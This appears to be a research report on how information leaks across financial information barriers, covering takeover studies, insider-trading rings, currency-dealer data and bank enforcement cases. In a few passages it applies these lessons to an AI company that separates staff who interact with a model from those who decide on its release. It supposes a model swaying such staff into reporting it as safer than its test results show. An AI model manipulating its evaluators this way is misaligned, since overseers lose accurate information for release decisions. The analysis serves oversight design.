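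Share prices can move before a deal is announced for reasons other than leaks. For example, well-connected companies might attract more gossip. The best evidence against this explanation comes from tender offers, in which a bidder goes directly to the shareholders and the target's management typically doesn't know until the announcement. Hasan and colleagues found that connections had no effect in these deals. If gossip were the explanation, connections should still have had an effect, because gossip doesn't depend on directors knowing about the bid. Connections also made no difference to the price more than two months before the announcement, or after it. Another test used the deaths of executives and directors as accidental changes in a company's connections, but it had only 35 observations, so it is weak evidence.

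The score counts chances to talk, so a high score doesn't mean any particular director said anything. Hasan and colleagues, like Bittner and colleagues, found little sign of leakage from the bidder's side, since the connections of the bidder's managers had little effect on the target's share price.

It is debatable whether a leak earns the target a better price. If bidders could tell that leaks had caused a rise in the share price, they could refuse to pay for it. Hasan and colleagues argue that bidders usually can't tell, and may raise their offers because the rise could reflect news they haven't heard. They cite Schwert, who found that offers went up by about as much as the share price had risen beforehand.

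### Tips that investigators traced

Ahern read 5,423 pages of documents from insider-trading cases that the SEC and the US Justice Department filed between 2009 and 2013, and recorded who told whom, when, and how they knew each other. The cases covered 183 networks, 622 people and 1,139 tips, with illegal profits of $928 million.

One of his chains of tips began in March 2007, when a credit analyst at UBS learned at work that a software company, Kronos, was about to be taken over. On 14 March he told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin the same day. She told two former business associates and two of her friends, and one of those friends passed it on again. By the time the deal became public on 23 March, the news had travelled at least six steps from the bank, and people in the chain had gained $2.9 million. The analyst had told a friend outside UBS directly, so a barrier between the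 bank's lending and trading departments could not have stopped the leak.

The 461 pairs of people in Ahern's data who passed tips had the following relationships. The shares add up to more than 100% because some pairs had more than one relationship. Ahern knew the distance for only 229 pairs.

| Relationship | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Median distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 162 | 35% | 28 |
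| Business | 160 | 35% | 19 |
| Family | 104 | 23% | 14 |
| None recorded | 98 | 21% | 81 |

Many of these ties began before the tipper took the job that gave them the secret. Ahern had meeting dates for about 70 of the pairs who weren't relatives, and 60% of those pairs had met before finishing their education. Many of the pairs with no recorded relationship were strangers introduced by an "expert network", a firm that arranges paid consultations between investors and people in an industry. One such firm introduced 22 of the 98 pairs.

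Where one person was the other's boss, the subordinate gave the tip in 63% of pairs. Children also tipped parents more often than parents tipped children. Ahern suggests that people with less status were trying to please people with more.

The table includes only people who received tips. Ahern used a database of public records to identify the friends and relatives whom the tippers passed over, and compared them with the recipients. Relatives as a group were less likely to receive a tip than unrelated associates, while people of the same sex and similar age as the tipper were more likely to receive one.

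Ahern's sample contains only cases that the authorities found, chose to bring and could describe in detail, and he warns that nobody can know all the ways they differ from the rest. Investigators look first at large and repeated trades, and big networks are easier to detect because more people trade and more people can talk. He therefore expects his sample to contain too many serial traders with large sums and too few people who traded once on a single tip. The SEC's lawyers also describe relationships to justify their allegations, so a tip between brothers makes a better case than a remark between near-strangers.

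Another gap, which matters more for banks, is that only four of the 622 people were investment bankers, compared with 24 lawyers and 107 top executives. The barriers may have worked on the bankers, or bankers may be good at avoiding detection. But the leaks that Haselmann and colleagues inferred would hardly appear in such cases, because the profit went to the bank's own account and no individual had an unexplained windfall.

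### Law firms

Lawyers who work on takeovers see the same secrets as the bankers. Matthew Kluger, who worked at several large American law firms, passed on news of his employers' deals for about 17 years, until his arrest in 2011. A middleman took the tips to a professional trader, and the three made more than $30 million. Early on, Kluger used deals he was working on himself. Later he looked for other lawyers' deals, and at his last firm he searched document titles on the computer system without opening the files, to leave less of a trail. A judge sentenced him to twelve years in prison in 2012.

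Steven Metro, a managing clerk at the New York law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, told a friend from law school about the firm's deals, and the friend told his own stockbroker. The friend would meet the broker at Grand Central station, show him a share symbol written on a scrap of paper or a napkin, and chew it up. The SEC charged Metro and the broker in 2014, and Metro later pleaded guilty.

A larger case began in 2026. The SEC (2026) accuses Nicolo Nourafchan, a lawyer who worked on mergers at several global firms, of stealing information about roughly a dozen deals from his employers. The SEC says the scheme took place between 2018 and 2024, in an announcement reproduced in Newsfile's *SEC Charges 21 Individuals with Alleged Wide-Reaching Insider Trading Scheme* (2026).

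According to a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the SEC alleges that a lawyer opened draft merger agreements, signing checklists and board presentations for deals he was not assigned to. He and a second lawyer then allegedly passed the information to 19 others, including friends, relatives and a hair stylist. Bloomberg's *Elite M&A Lawyers Fed Massive Insider-Trading Ring, US Says* (2026) adds that he allegedly recruited a former classmate by telling him of a "side business" and viewed files in preview or read-only mode to avoid detection.

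Most of this remains unproven. One defendant, a trader and chief executive based in Dubai, has pleaded guilty, as Law360 reported in *CEO Cops To Conspiracy In BigLaw Insider Trading Case*. The other defendants may argue that they were not part of a single conspiracy. Mondaq's *Federal Prosecutors Bring Criminal Charges Against Attorneys For Insider Trading* cites a 2023 appeal ruling that similar conduct by people who were unaware of one another does not amount to a single conspiracy.

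In November 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a former employee of another leading firm, Cravath, Swaine & Moore, with insider trading (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading*). The deals at issue include Paramount Skydance's $110 billion acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery (Bishop, 2026, *Ex-Cravath Staffer Charged With Insider Trading*). The defendant was a document processing specialist, and a later court filing mentioned a possible plea deal, according to Law360's *Ex-Cravath Staffer In Plea Talks After Insider Trading Charge*.

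Neither Metro nor the Cravath employee was advising on a deal. Kluger and, according to the SEC, Nourafchan could look up deals unrelated to their own work. Nobody would have put an ethical screen around these people, because they had no known conflict. Tighter file permissions would have hindered them more than separating them from colleagues. The alleged use of preview mode was an attempt to avoid leaving the kind of file-access records that American examiners had praised at brokerage firms.

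### Remarks, favours and schemes

A fund manager's well-timed purchase might follow a loan officer's careless remark in the canteen, a favor to an old friend, or an agreement to split the profits. The purchase looks the same in the trading records in each case, so Massa and Rehman, Mooney, and Hasan and colleagues can't separate the three.

Chance remarks are the hardest leaks to count, because they leave no payment or string of messages, and an investigator who found one might not have a case. They could explain the link between distance and trading, but friendship explains it just as well. Chance remarks also fit badly with the findings on takeovers. Bankers and managers on the acquirer's side know the same secret and are presumably just as careless, so careless talk should cause leaks on both sides. Bittner and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues found leakage on the target's side, where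 people gain from it, and little or none on the acquirer's side. An estimate close to zero doesn't prove that nobody on the acquirer's side ever talked, but it makes pure carelessness an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

Most of the court cases involve schemes for profit, partly because these schemes run for years and partly because the money makes them easier to detect. Kluger and Metro both used a middleman, which kept them away from the trading. Moving such people to a different floor would do little to stop them. Logs and file permissions are more likely to work, because a schemer has to keep going back for new information.

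Favours are probably the most common reason for a deliberate leak, although no study here measures their share. Of the 622 people in Ahern's cases, 223 did not trade, so they made no trading profit of their own. Some will have taken a cut of someone else's profit, but others seem to have wanted a friend's gratitude or a boss's approval. Organisations exchange favours too. *Friendly Investing and Information Sharing in the Asset Management Industry* starts from the idea that fund managers buy certain shares to please a financial group, in the hope of receiving information later. If so, the funds that held clients' shares out of loyalty could be the same ones that traded on tips.

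An AI company that kept interlocutors apart from deciders would have to worry most about information passed as a favour or in a casual remark. An interlocutor who tells an old friend among the deciders that the system is safer than its test results suggest is not doing it for money, and may see it as helping the friend decide well. If the friend is also the interlocutor's boss, the message would go from subordinate to boss, as did most of the tips between bosses and subordinates in Ahern's study.

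## Currency dealers and their affiliated funds: a barrier that seems to have held

Most of the studies of loans and takeovers found signs of leakage, but Lee and colleagues found none between currency dealers and the investment funds in the same banking groups. They conclude that the barriers work, and they take this as evidence that regulators can control what passes between companies with the same owner. The figures below come from the December 2024 version of the paper. Nathan announced on 29 September 2026 that the *Journal of Financial Economics* had accepted the paper, and its estimates may have changed since the 2024 version.

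A currency dealer quotes prices at which it will exchange one currency for another. Customers such as pension funds and hedge funds trade with it directly, not on an exchange, so the dealer learns what they want before anyone else does. Suppose an insurer asks a big bank's dealer to sell $300 million worth of shekels, Israel's currency, which will probably push the shekel down. If someone on the dealer's desk warns a fund in the same group that holds $50 million worth of shekels, the fund can sell first. If the shekel then falls by 0.5%, the fund has avoided a $250,000 loss. The insurer gets a worse price because the fund's sales have already lowered it.

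### A market with both kinds of affiliate

The Bank of Israel, the country's central bank, collects reports of nearly every trade in shekels, including the names of both firms. Lee and colleagues used about 20 million of these trades, from January 2019 to March 2024. The shekel market is small, but its largest dealers are also the largest in the dollar market, and 87% of the trades exchange shekels for dollars.

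The banking groups in the data own both a dealer and funds. The rules require an information barrier between the dealer and the group's funds, but not between one fund and another, so the researchers could compare affiliates that have a barrier between them with affiliates that don't. The dealers trade heavily with outside funds and almost never with their own group's funds. Lee and colleagues put the total over the whole period at $5.51.

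Israel does not require or enforce these barriers. Its law forbids an Israeli holding company from owning both a dealer and another kind of investment firm, and no Israeli dealer in the data has an affiliated fund. The pressure to maintain the barriers comes from foreign regulators, mainly the SEC, whose authority extends to all the activities of any banking group active in the United States, as every group in the sample is. Lee and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a group that reported suspicious trades to the Bank of Israel was not reporting them to the regulator that polices its barrier, and so had little reason to falsify its reports.

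### How the test works

Lee and colleagues could not observe conversations, and some leaks involve no conversation. *Turning a blind eye* (Peluso, 2020), a study of large investment banks in New York, describes staff getting around the barriers through unspoken, bodily exchanges that are not in themselves illegal. Recorded telephone lines would miss gestures such as a raised eyebrow. Lee and colleagues looked for the effect of a leak on trading, however the information travelled.

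Lee and colleagues first identified the days on which a dealer made an exceptionally large trade. In standard theory, traders trade more when their private information is more valuable, and the researchers' own data supported this. A dealer's largest trades should therefore fall on days when it has information worth passing on. The researchers argue that if a dealer tells its affiliated funds nothing on those days, it is unlikely to tell them anything when it knows less.

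Next, they added up the shekels that each affiliated fund bought and sold on each day around the large trade. They counted purchases and sales together, because a fund that learns something useful should trade more, whether it buys or sells.

A fund might also trade more because of public news. If the Bank of Israel unexpectedly raises interest rates, the dealer and the fund may both trade heavily without speaking to each other. The researchers therefore compared the affiliated fund with an unrelated fund, which has a different owner and never trades with the dealer. Both funds are exposed to the same news and to the knock-on effects of the large trade itself, so only the difference between them counts as a sign of a leak. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

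The comparison doesn't rule out one innocent explanation, that the dealer and its affiliated fund subscribe to the same data service and the unrelated fund doesn't. Lee and colleagues reason that shared data would reach some affiliates before it prompted the dealer's large trade, so the affiliates' trading volume would start to rise before that trade, but they found no early rise.

The test may have found no leaks because it could not detect them, so the researchers also ran it on connected funds, which regularly trade with the dealer. Earlier research had shown that dealers share information with such funds. The researchers left out any fund that traded with the dealer on the day of its large trade or afterwards, because those trades could have looked like a reaction to information.

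They also needed to know whether companies in the same group would share information without a barrier. If not, a lack of sharing would not show that the barrier worked. To find out, they compared sister funds, which have the same owner and no barrier between them, with unrelated funds.

### Customers learned more than affiliates

Lee and colleagues measured the reactions in standard deviations of a firm's daily volume, or how far that volume typically strays from its average. If a fund's standard deviation is $10 million, a reaction of 0.76 standard deviations means $7.6 million of extra trading that day. The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

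| Who made the large trade | Whose trading the researchers measured | Rise in daily volume (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Funds in the same group, behind the barrier | None detected; at most 0.53 | |
| Dealer | Outside funds that often trade with it | 0.76 | 0.132 |
| Fund | Dealers in the same group, behind the barrier | None detected; at most 0.082 | |
| Fund | Outside dealers that often trade with it | 0.182 | 0.028 |
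| Fund | Sister funds that use different dealers | 1.80 | 0.248 |
| Fund | Sister funds that use some of the same dealers | 3.15 | 0.347 |

Funds behind the barrier traded no more than unrelated funds before, on or after the day of their dealer's large trade. Outside funds that often dealt with that dealer did trade more, and sister funds reacted to one another most strongly. A dealer that serves two sister funds may have told them both the same thing, and the gap between 1.80 and 3.15 shows how much such a common source can inflate the measure. The 1.80 figure is therefore the fairer one to compare with the others.

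The researchers also tested hedge funds and other funds, large and small firms, and crisis and calm periods separately, and found no leakage across the barrier in any of them. These checks add less evidence than one might expect from so many, because each uses fewer trades and so could miss a larger leak than a test on the full sample could.

The information seems to have passed between firms that do business together rather than firms with the same owner. In the takeovers that Bittner and colleagues studied, news also seems to have passed between banks that did business together. A barrier inside a group may stop information from reaching colleagues but not contacts at other firms.

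### How much leakage the result allows

The result for leaks from dealers to their own funds is less precise than Lee and colleagues say. The data rule out a reaction above 0.53 standard deviations, but that is about 70% of the reaction of outside funds that regularly trade with the dealer. The outside funds' figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error that extends down to about 0.50. So the data can't rule out that a dealer's own funds learn more than half as much from it as its regular customers do.

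The evidence that the barrier held is stronger for information passing from funds to dealers. The dealer in a fund's own group seems to learn less about the fund's large trades than outside dealers do. The upper limit for the group's own dealer is 0.082, which is 45% of the 0.182 found for outside dealers, and the lower limit for outside dealers is about 0.13.

The comparison with sister funds is the strongest evidence that something held the information back. The highest figure consistent with the data for walled-off funds is less than a third of the estimate for sister funds. It is also less than half of the low end of the sister funds' margin of error, which is about 1.3.

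An average is also a poor measure of how often a barrier fails. If each leak made a walled-off fund trade an extra 1.80 standard deviations, as sister funds do on average, then an average of 0.53 would mean that dealers leaked about three in ten large trades. They could have leaked more if a typical leak had a smaller effect. Nothing in the data suggests that the true rate is near this limit, and it may be zero. But if one banking group in ten leaked every time and the rest never did, the average would be only 0.18, and the test would probably miss the leaks.

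### Leaks that would not show up in volume

Counting purchases and sales together can hide a leak. Suppose a fund plans to buy $10 million worth of shekels, hears that the dealer's customer is about to sell, and sells $10 million worth instead. The leak has reversed the fund's trade, but its volume is the same. A fund that hears the news and decides to wait will trade less, which could cancel out the extra trading of another fund that acted on a tip. Haselmann and colleagues could measure whether banks traded in the right direction because a company's news showed which direction was right.

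The records also cover only trades that involve the shekel. If the dealer's secret is really about the dollar, the affiliated fund can use it by trading dollars against euros or yen, and those trades would not appear in the records.

The choice of days could matter more. Lee and colleagues assume that a group that keeps quiet about its most valuable secrets will keep quiet about the others. This would be reasonable if the danger of getting caught were the same for all secrets, but a very large trade attracts attention from customers and compliance staff. The German banks had their edge before news that moved a share price by 2% to 10%, but none before larger moves. If people in currency markets are as careful, the medium-sized trades that the study set aside would be a better place to look for leaks than the largest ones.

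Lee and colleagues infer from sister funds that dealers and funds would share intensely if nobody stopped them. There is also some doubt about this inference, because sister funds may have the same portfolio manager, or a committee that sets one view of the shekel for all of them. If the committee decides on Monday to sell shekels and three funds do so that afternoon, each will appear to react to the others, though nobody has tipped anyone off. The volumes would rise on the same day, so the check for an early rise wouldn't catch it. Dealers and funds do different work and would probably share less than sister funds appear to, even without a barrier, so the 1.80 may overstate what the barrier prevents.

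The study also covers only 2019 to 2024, when the tighter requirements that regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis were already in place. It can show that information did not visibly cross the barrier in those years, but not that it crossed before the requirements changed. The claim that regulation made the difference therefore depends on the comparison with sister funds.

### An older American study that found little

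Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu had also looked for leaks and found few before Lee and colleagues did. In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (2012), they used trading records broken down by broker to test whether investment banks' clients trade on what the banks know. They looked at connections through takeover advice, lending and managing sales of new shares. Using several approaches, they found little evidence that clients profited from these connections, and concluded that institutional investors are more reluctant to exploit such information than the press and other researchers had supposed.

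Their study partly challenged the kind of evidence others had used. They wrote that institutions often have access to inside information, but that researchers knew relatively little about whether institutions exploited it through short-term trading. Quarterly reports of what funds hold are a poor way to find out. A fund that buys Birch shares on a tip on 3 May and sells them on 20 May, after the bid, will report the same holding at the end of March and the end of June. Quarterly data can therefore hide leaks, and they also leave the date of a purchase uncertain, as in Mooney's study of takeover targets.

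Some studies with finer data still find leaks, though. Haselmann and colleagues found them in records of individual trades, using a measure of net purchases taken from Griffin and colleagues. Bittner and colleagues also found leaks in records of this kind. The results probably differ because the German banks' edge came from their own trading, not from their clients'.

A shortage of suspicious trades can also mean that people hid them. An investor tipped by one bank can place the order through another, so records broken down by broker would show the trade at a firm with no connection to the deal. The records could look much the same if the investor had not used the tip.

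### Why the German banks look different

Lee and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference from the German results. The German data run from 2012 to 2017, when regulators were still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The shekel data start in 2019, when banks had had more time to build their barriers and regulators had begun to fine them for weak ones.

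The other evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. The German study found similar signs of leakage before and after Germany's reform took effect in 2016. Griffin and colleagues found little leakage in what appear to be American trades from 1997 to 2002, well before the tighter rules. Lee and colleagues cite Kondor and Pintér, who studied a period after the crisis and found that funds made more money when their affiliated dealers did a larger share of their trading with well-connected clients. That looks like information about clients' orders reaching the funds, which is the leak that Lee and colleagues could not find.

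The dealers' information also lost its value faster than a lender's. A loan officer may learn that a company is planning a takeover weeks before anyone else, and the news may move its share price by 5% or more. A currency dealer's knowledge of a large order loses its value within a few days, because exchange rates reflect news almost at once. A careless remark a week later is useless to the fund. For the fund to profit, someone at the dealer has to contact it quickly, probably on a recorded line, so leaks through carelessness or old friendship should be rarer than in lending. Dealers still shared information with their regular customers, but they already talk to those customers all day.

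The barriers differ even more than the information. The German loan officers and traders worked for the same bank, and the law required its risk managers to look at both. The bank also received the profits from the traders' positions. The currency dealers and funds are separate companies that do practically no business with each other. Most of a fund's trading gains go to its investors, and the group earns mainly fees, so it has less to gain from a leak than a German bank did.

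The simplest explanation is that the two sets of results don't conflict. Tips on about one trade in twelve could account for the German lenders' edge. If currency dealers leaked one large trade in twelve, and each leak had as strong an effect as sister funds have on each other, the affiliated funds' volume would rise by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. That is far below the 0.53 that the test could rule out. Dealers in the shekel market could therefore have leaked to funds at the German rate for the whole five years without it showing in these results. The study is good evidence against routine sharing, but much weaker evidence against occasional tips.

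Even if the barrier held completely, an AI company would find it hard to copy. A fund can do its job with no contact with its group's dealer, but an AI company's deciders need the interlocutors' findings. A barrier between deciders and interlocutors therefore has to let some information through, as the one between German lenders and risk managers did.

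## Enforcement cases at Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and MUFG

Courts and regulators can demand emails and question the people involved, so their cases give better evidence than trading records of what staff on the two sides of a barrier said to each other. The four cases below are an Australian lawsuit that the bank won, two American settlements and a Japanese administrative action. They are far too few to measure how often barriers leak, but they describe the routes information takes in detail that trading data lack.

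### Citigroup and the cigarette on the pavement

In 2005 Citigroup's investment bankers in Australia were advising Toll, a transport company, on a bid for Patrick, a port operator that also owned most of an airline. The bankers worked on the private side of Citigroup's information barrier, while Andrew Manchee, one of five proprietary traders, worked on the public side. He could hold up to A$10 million of a leading company's shares overnight. Toll planned to announce its bid on Monday 22 August. On the Friday afternoon before, when rumours of a bid were widespread, Manchee bought more than a million Patrick shares for Citigroup at about A$6 each. Justice Jacobson of the Federal Court of Australia reconstructed that afternoon's events in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007).

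Mark Bartels, a private-side manager whose team had spent months discreetly buying Patrick shares on Toll's behalf, noticed that Citigroup was trading heavily. He called Malcolm Sinclair, the head of equities. Sinclair's division was on the public side, but he sat on the private side and knew about the bid. Shortly after 3 pm, Sinclair asked Paul Darwell, one of his public-side managers, who was buying, and Darwell found out it was Manchee. Sinclair also told Darwell that "we may have a problem". Darwell thought the rumours might be true and that Citigroup might be involved, but he didn't ask, because the answer might have made it impossible for him to do his job.

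Darwell then rang Manchee and suggested they go down for a cigarette. On the pavement outside the office, he asked how many shares Manchee had bought and why he was buying so aggressively, and told him not to buy any more. Manchee went back to his desk and sold 192,352 of the shares over the next half hour. He kept about 950,000, and when Patrick's shares opened at A$7.15 on Monday, Citigroup was roughly A$1 million ahead on them.

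That Friday evening, the chief executive of the Australian investment bank, the general counsel, Sinclair and a senior compliance manager rang Bartels to ask whether they should tell Toll about the trading. He thought it unnecessary, and nobody told Toll before it announced the bid. Meanwhile, the stock exchange's surveillance staff had noticed the surge in Patrick's share price and trading volume and referred Citigroup to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator.

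ASIC accepted that Manchee had no inside information when he bought the shares. Its first insider-trading claim was about the sale. Manchee's boss, Darwell, had taken him outside and told him, without giving a reason, to stop buying shares in a company that everyone expected Toll to bid for. ASIC argued that Manchee would have worked out from this instruction that Citigroup was advising Toll, and so held inside information when he sold. When ASIC questioned him, Manchee said he had probably assumed that the order had something to do with the rumours. He also said it could have occurred to him that Darwell knew something about Citigroup's involvement, but he denied that this was obvious.

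Jacobson rejected the claim for two reasons. Under Australian law, a company is taken to know what its officers know, and a trader who took no part in running the business was not an officer. Jacobson also found that Manchee had not drawn the conclusion that ASIC alleged. A vague suspicion that Citigroup was somehow involved was not enough. ASIC had to prove that he supposed precisely that Citigroup was acting for Toll, and its lawyers had never put that to him in those words.

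Jacobson believed Manchee's explanation that he sold because Darwell, who supervised his risk, thought he was holding too many Patrick shares. The sale fits this account, because a trader who expected a bid on Monday should have kept his shares. By selling, Manchee gave up at least A$0.70 a share compared with Monday's opening price, or about A$135,000. But the evidence isn't conclusive, since a trader who had guessed the truth might also sell some shares to make his position look less suspicious.

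Although ASIC lost on the facts, Jacobson accepted in principle its argument that a conclusion drawn from a hint, whether given in words or by conduct, can count as inside information. An instruction to stop trading can therefore legally count as a leak.

ASIC's second insider-trading claim was that Citigroup had traded while its senior officers knew about the bid. Citigroup relied on a defence for firms whose arrangements "could reasonably be expected to ensure" that the trader didn't receive the information. Jacobson found that Citigroup's arrangements met this test, which did not require perfection. He also found that Sinclair had departed from the bank's written procedures by speaking to Darwell before clearing it with lawyers or compliance staff. He did not criticise Sinclair, and said that no firm could write procedures for every conceivable risk and get its employees to follow them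 all.

The last group of claims, that Citigroup had breached a duty of loyalty to Toll, failed because Citigroup's contract with Toll excluded that duty.

The ruling is weaker evidence for Citigroup's barrier than it may appear. The evidence about the barrier came from an 83-page statement by the compliance manager, Peter Monaci, which his solicitors had drafted. ASIC did not challenge him on whether the measures were adequate, and it called no witness on what other banks did. Jacobson said he would have found the statement more convincing if Monaci had been more involved in writing it. Jacobson attributed the good outcome to Darwell's discretion, and warned that such a result "may not always prevail in the pressured environment of investment banking". He also repeated an earlier judge's remark that people who meet daily can communicate without words, even by avoiding someone they usually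 see.

### How a restriction gives away a secret

Once Bartels had noticed the trades, Sinclair had no safe option, because keeping quiet might let Citigroup go on buying shares in its client's target and speaking up might reveal the deal to the public side. Risk managers at the German banks faced the same difficulty whenever they cut a trader's limit because of something they had learned from the lending side.

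How much a trader can infer from an order depends on how often managers give the same order for other reasons. Suppose the head of a trading desk tells traders to stop buying a share fifty times a year, twice because of a secret deal. A trader who receives the order should then see a one in 25 chance of a deal. If the head of the desk never gave the order for ordinary reasons, every order would mean a deal. Supervising Manchee's risk was part of Darwell's job, which made an innocent explanation for his order more plausible. But the rumours, the walk to the pavement and Darwell's failure to give a reason all made a deal more likely than the order alone did.

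When Sinclair proposed calling Darwell in to discuss the trades, Monaci stopped him and pointed out that Darwell was on the public side. Monaci then suggested telling Darwell that the bank had picked up the trading on surveillance and, given the rise in the price, expected a query from the stock exchange. This explanation, meant to protect the barrier, was partly false. Monaci did expect an official inquiry, but Bartels had spotted the trades, not surveillance.

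Citigroup's compliance staff kept Toll and Patrick on a watch list and added them to the restricted list only after Toll announced its bid, because restricting them earlier would have signalled a deal. ASIC argued that Citigroup should have brought its proprietary traders over the wall before the bid, as it could do with analysts. Jacobson disagreed, partly because this could also have sent a signal to the market.

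Citigroup's well-known transport analyst, Jason Smith, published nothing about Patrick on the Friday, although the company had lowered its profit forecast the day before. The stock exchange told ASIC that his silence might have triggered some of the buying, particularly Citigroup's own. One of the exchange's analysts testified that the silence was the clue to the jump in the price. If Smith was silent because Citigroup had restricted him, the barrier itself had leaked information to the whole market. Jacobson thought the clue was visible only with hindsight, and he noted that no report at the time had linked Citigroup to the bid.

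A firm could make such signals less revealing by imposing the same restrictions when it has no secret. It could have analysts skip reports at random, or have managers regularly tell traders to reduce their positions without giving a reason. This would cost money and annoy people, and it would only work if the firm did it often. An AI company would face the same choice if it kept an interlocutor out of a meeting about releasing a model. If it did so only when it feared that the model had swayed the interlocutor, the people at the meeting could infer that fear from the interlocutor's absence.

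### Goldman Sachs and the weekly huddles

The two sides at Citigroup spoke because of an emergency, whereas Goldman Sachs planned weekly meetings, called huddles, between its research analysts and traders. A 2003 settlement over research had separated analysts at the big American banks from their investment bankers, but the huddles were with traders.

In the Goldman case, the confidential information was the analysts' own work. They rated shares as Buy, Neutral or Sell, and the firm kept a "Conviction List" of their best ideas. A rating change can move a share price, so Goldman's policies classed it as material information and required analysts to tell all clients at once. Anyone who hears about an upgrade early can buy before the other clients do.

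According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2012), from 2006 to 2011 Goldman typically held weekly meetings, called huddles, for each research sector, where analysts gave traders their best short-term ideas. The traders mostly dealt with customers, but until 2009 some of those attending could also take large long-term positions for Goldman itself. In 2007 the firm began having analysts phone ideas from the huddles to about 180 hedge funds and investment managers, chosen for the commissions they paid or might pay.

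Analysts had good reason to help traders and sales staff, whose feedback counted towards their evaluations. Goldman also gave analysts extra credit for good ratings from its priority clients. One manager emailed her team that they were responsible for finding ideas that would make money for the trading desk. Goldman tracked how some of the analysts' ideas performed, and one analyst boasted in a written evaluation of having the highest total return of anyone contributing to the list.

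Goldman prohibited analysts from revealing forthcoming rating changes, but allowed them to share "short-term" trading ideas without telling all clients. It never properly defined "short-term". The ratings covered the next six or twelve months, and some analysts thought a short-term idea could cover up to eleven months. In 2007 compliance staff drafted a rule about huddles for the research manual, but Goldman never adopted it.

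The SEC described three cases without naming the companies. In July 2008 an analyst had already proposed downgrading a company and scheduled a meeting with the committee that approved rating changes when he discussed it at a huddle. According to the script, he expected it and certain others to be "under pressure". He downgraded it from Neutral to Sell the next day. Another analyst discussed a company at a huddle after drafting a report upgrading it to Buy. He upgraded it four business days after the huddle. In the third case, an analyst discussed a stock at a huddle four days after recommending it for the Conviction List. The SEC found no record that anyone from compliance attended any of the three huddles.

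In the scripts as the SEC described them, no analyst announced a rating change. The analysts gave opinions that pointed in the same direction as a change, which the rules on short-term ideas seemed to permit. A trader who had attended enough huddles could learn which opinions tended to come before a change. An AI company would have the same weakness if it made interlocutors withhold their conclusions about a model from the deciders but let them share informal impressions every week.

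The SEC also found hundreds of occasions between January 2007 and August 2009 when a rating changed within five business days of the stock coming up in a huddle, in a script or on the list of tracked ideas. Chance alone would produce many such cases. Goldman held about seven huddles a week, some of which covered 15 or 20 stocks, so analysts may have discussed stocks about 10,000 times over the period. If the typical rating changed once a year, a change would follow a discussion within five business days about 2% of the time, producing some 200 cases without any leaks. The SEC objected that Goldman had investigated very few of the cases, so nobody could tell which were coincidences and which were leaks.

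Compliance staff attended some huddles at first, but they came less often from 2008 and missed hundreds in all. They began attending more often in August 2009, after the press reported on the huddles and regulators began investigating. Goldman ended both programmes in 2011.

The SEC (2012) announced a $22 million penalty against Goldman in April 2012, half of it to be paid to FINRA in a related case. Goldman also accepted a censure and agreed to review its procedures. It admitted only the facts it had already conceded in a settlement with Massachusetts, and neither admitted nor denied the rest. The SEC charged it with failing to control a serious risk that analysts would share inside information. Such a failure breaches the 1988 duty even if no analyst shares any.

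Goldman had already paid the SEC a $5 million penalty in 2003 over inside information about US Treasury bonds that it had obtained from outside consultants. It had rules on confidential information then too, but the SEC found that they should have specifically mentioned consultants as a source. In both cases, the firm had found a new way to obtain or use information and relied on its general rules to cover it.

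### Morgan Stanley and the block trades

A block trade is a sale of a very large number of shares at once. Suppose a founder wants to sell 5 million shares that trade at $40. She invites several banks to bid, and the winner buys all the shares at $39 and resells them to investors. If the price falls below $39 before the bank resells the shares, the bank loses money. The bank therefore wants to line up buyers in advance, but the founder wants secrecy, because anyone who knows about the sale can sell the shares short and push the price down before she sells.

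In January 2024, the SEC (2024) charged Morgan Stanley and Pawan Passi, the former head of its block-trading desk, with a multi-year fraud. From June 2018 to August 2021, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024), two members of the desk told some investors about block trades that the bank was negotiating or that sellers had invited it to bid on. The sellers had asked for confidentiality, and the bank's policies required it.

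FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley agrees to pay more than $249M to settle SEC charges* reports the SEC's account of the scheme. The desk understood that the investors would use the information to sell the shares short. If Morgan Stanley won the trade, the investors asked it for some of the block, which they used to return the shares they had borrowed. The bank took less risk because it already had buyers.

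In the founder's case, a hedge fund that hears of the sale might sell 1 million shares short at $40. If the price falls to $39.50, the bank may offer her $38.50 instead of $39, which costs her $2.5 million. The fund then buys 1 million of her shares from the bank at $38.75 and makes $1.25 million. The bank has sold a fifth of the block at once, at a profit, and gained the fund's goodwill.

According to Investment Executive's *Morgan Stanley sanctioned for misusing block info*, the authorities alleged that the bank had routinely leaked information about block trades, both to limit its own market risk and to win more trading business. Federal prosecutors in New York brought a parallel case. Bittner and colleagues inferred the same kind of incentive from trading around takeovers, where a leak seemed to benefit the adviser.

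The SEC treated the leaks to investors as fraud, but it also found that Morgan Stanley had failed to enforce its internal information barriers. The block-trade desk, on the private side, had discussed block trades with a trading division on the public side. Sound internal barriers would not have stopped the leaks to investors or kept the UBS analyst from telling his friend about Kronos, because the investors and the friend were outside the banks.

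Morgan Stanley and Passi both settled. The bank agreed to pay about $249 million, consisting of about $138 million of illicit gains, $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty, according to TipRanks' *Morgan Stanley to pay more than $249M to settle SEC fraud charges*. Finextra's *SEC charges Morgan Stanley and former exec with fraud* reports that the bank admitted making false statements in connection with the trades and settled after an investigation that lasted years.

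### Client information at MUFG

Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) is Japan's largest banking group. It owns a commercial bank, MUFG Bank, and has two securities joint ventures with Morgan Stanley. Japanese law prohibits a securities firm from exchanging non-public client information with the other financial firms in its group. This barrier protects the client more than the market. Suppose a company's finance director tells her bank that she plans to sell new shares, and asks it not to tell its securities arm because she wants several firms to compete for the work on equal terms. If the securities arm hears of the plan anyway, it can start preparing its pitch before its rivals know about the sale.

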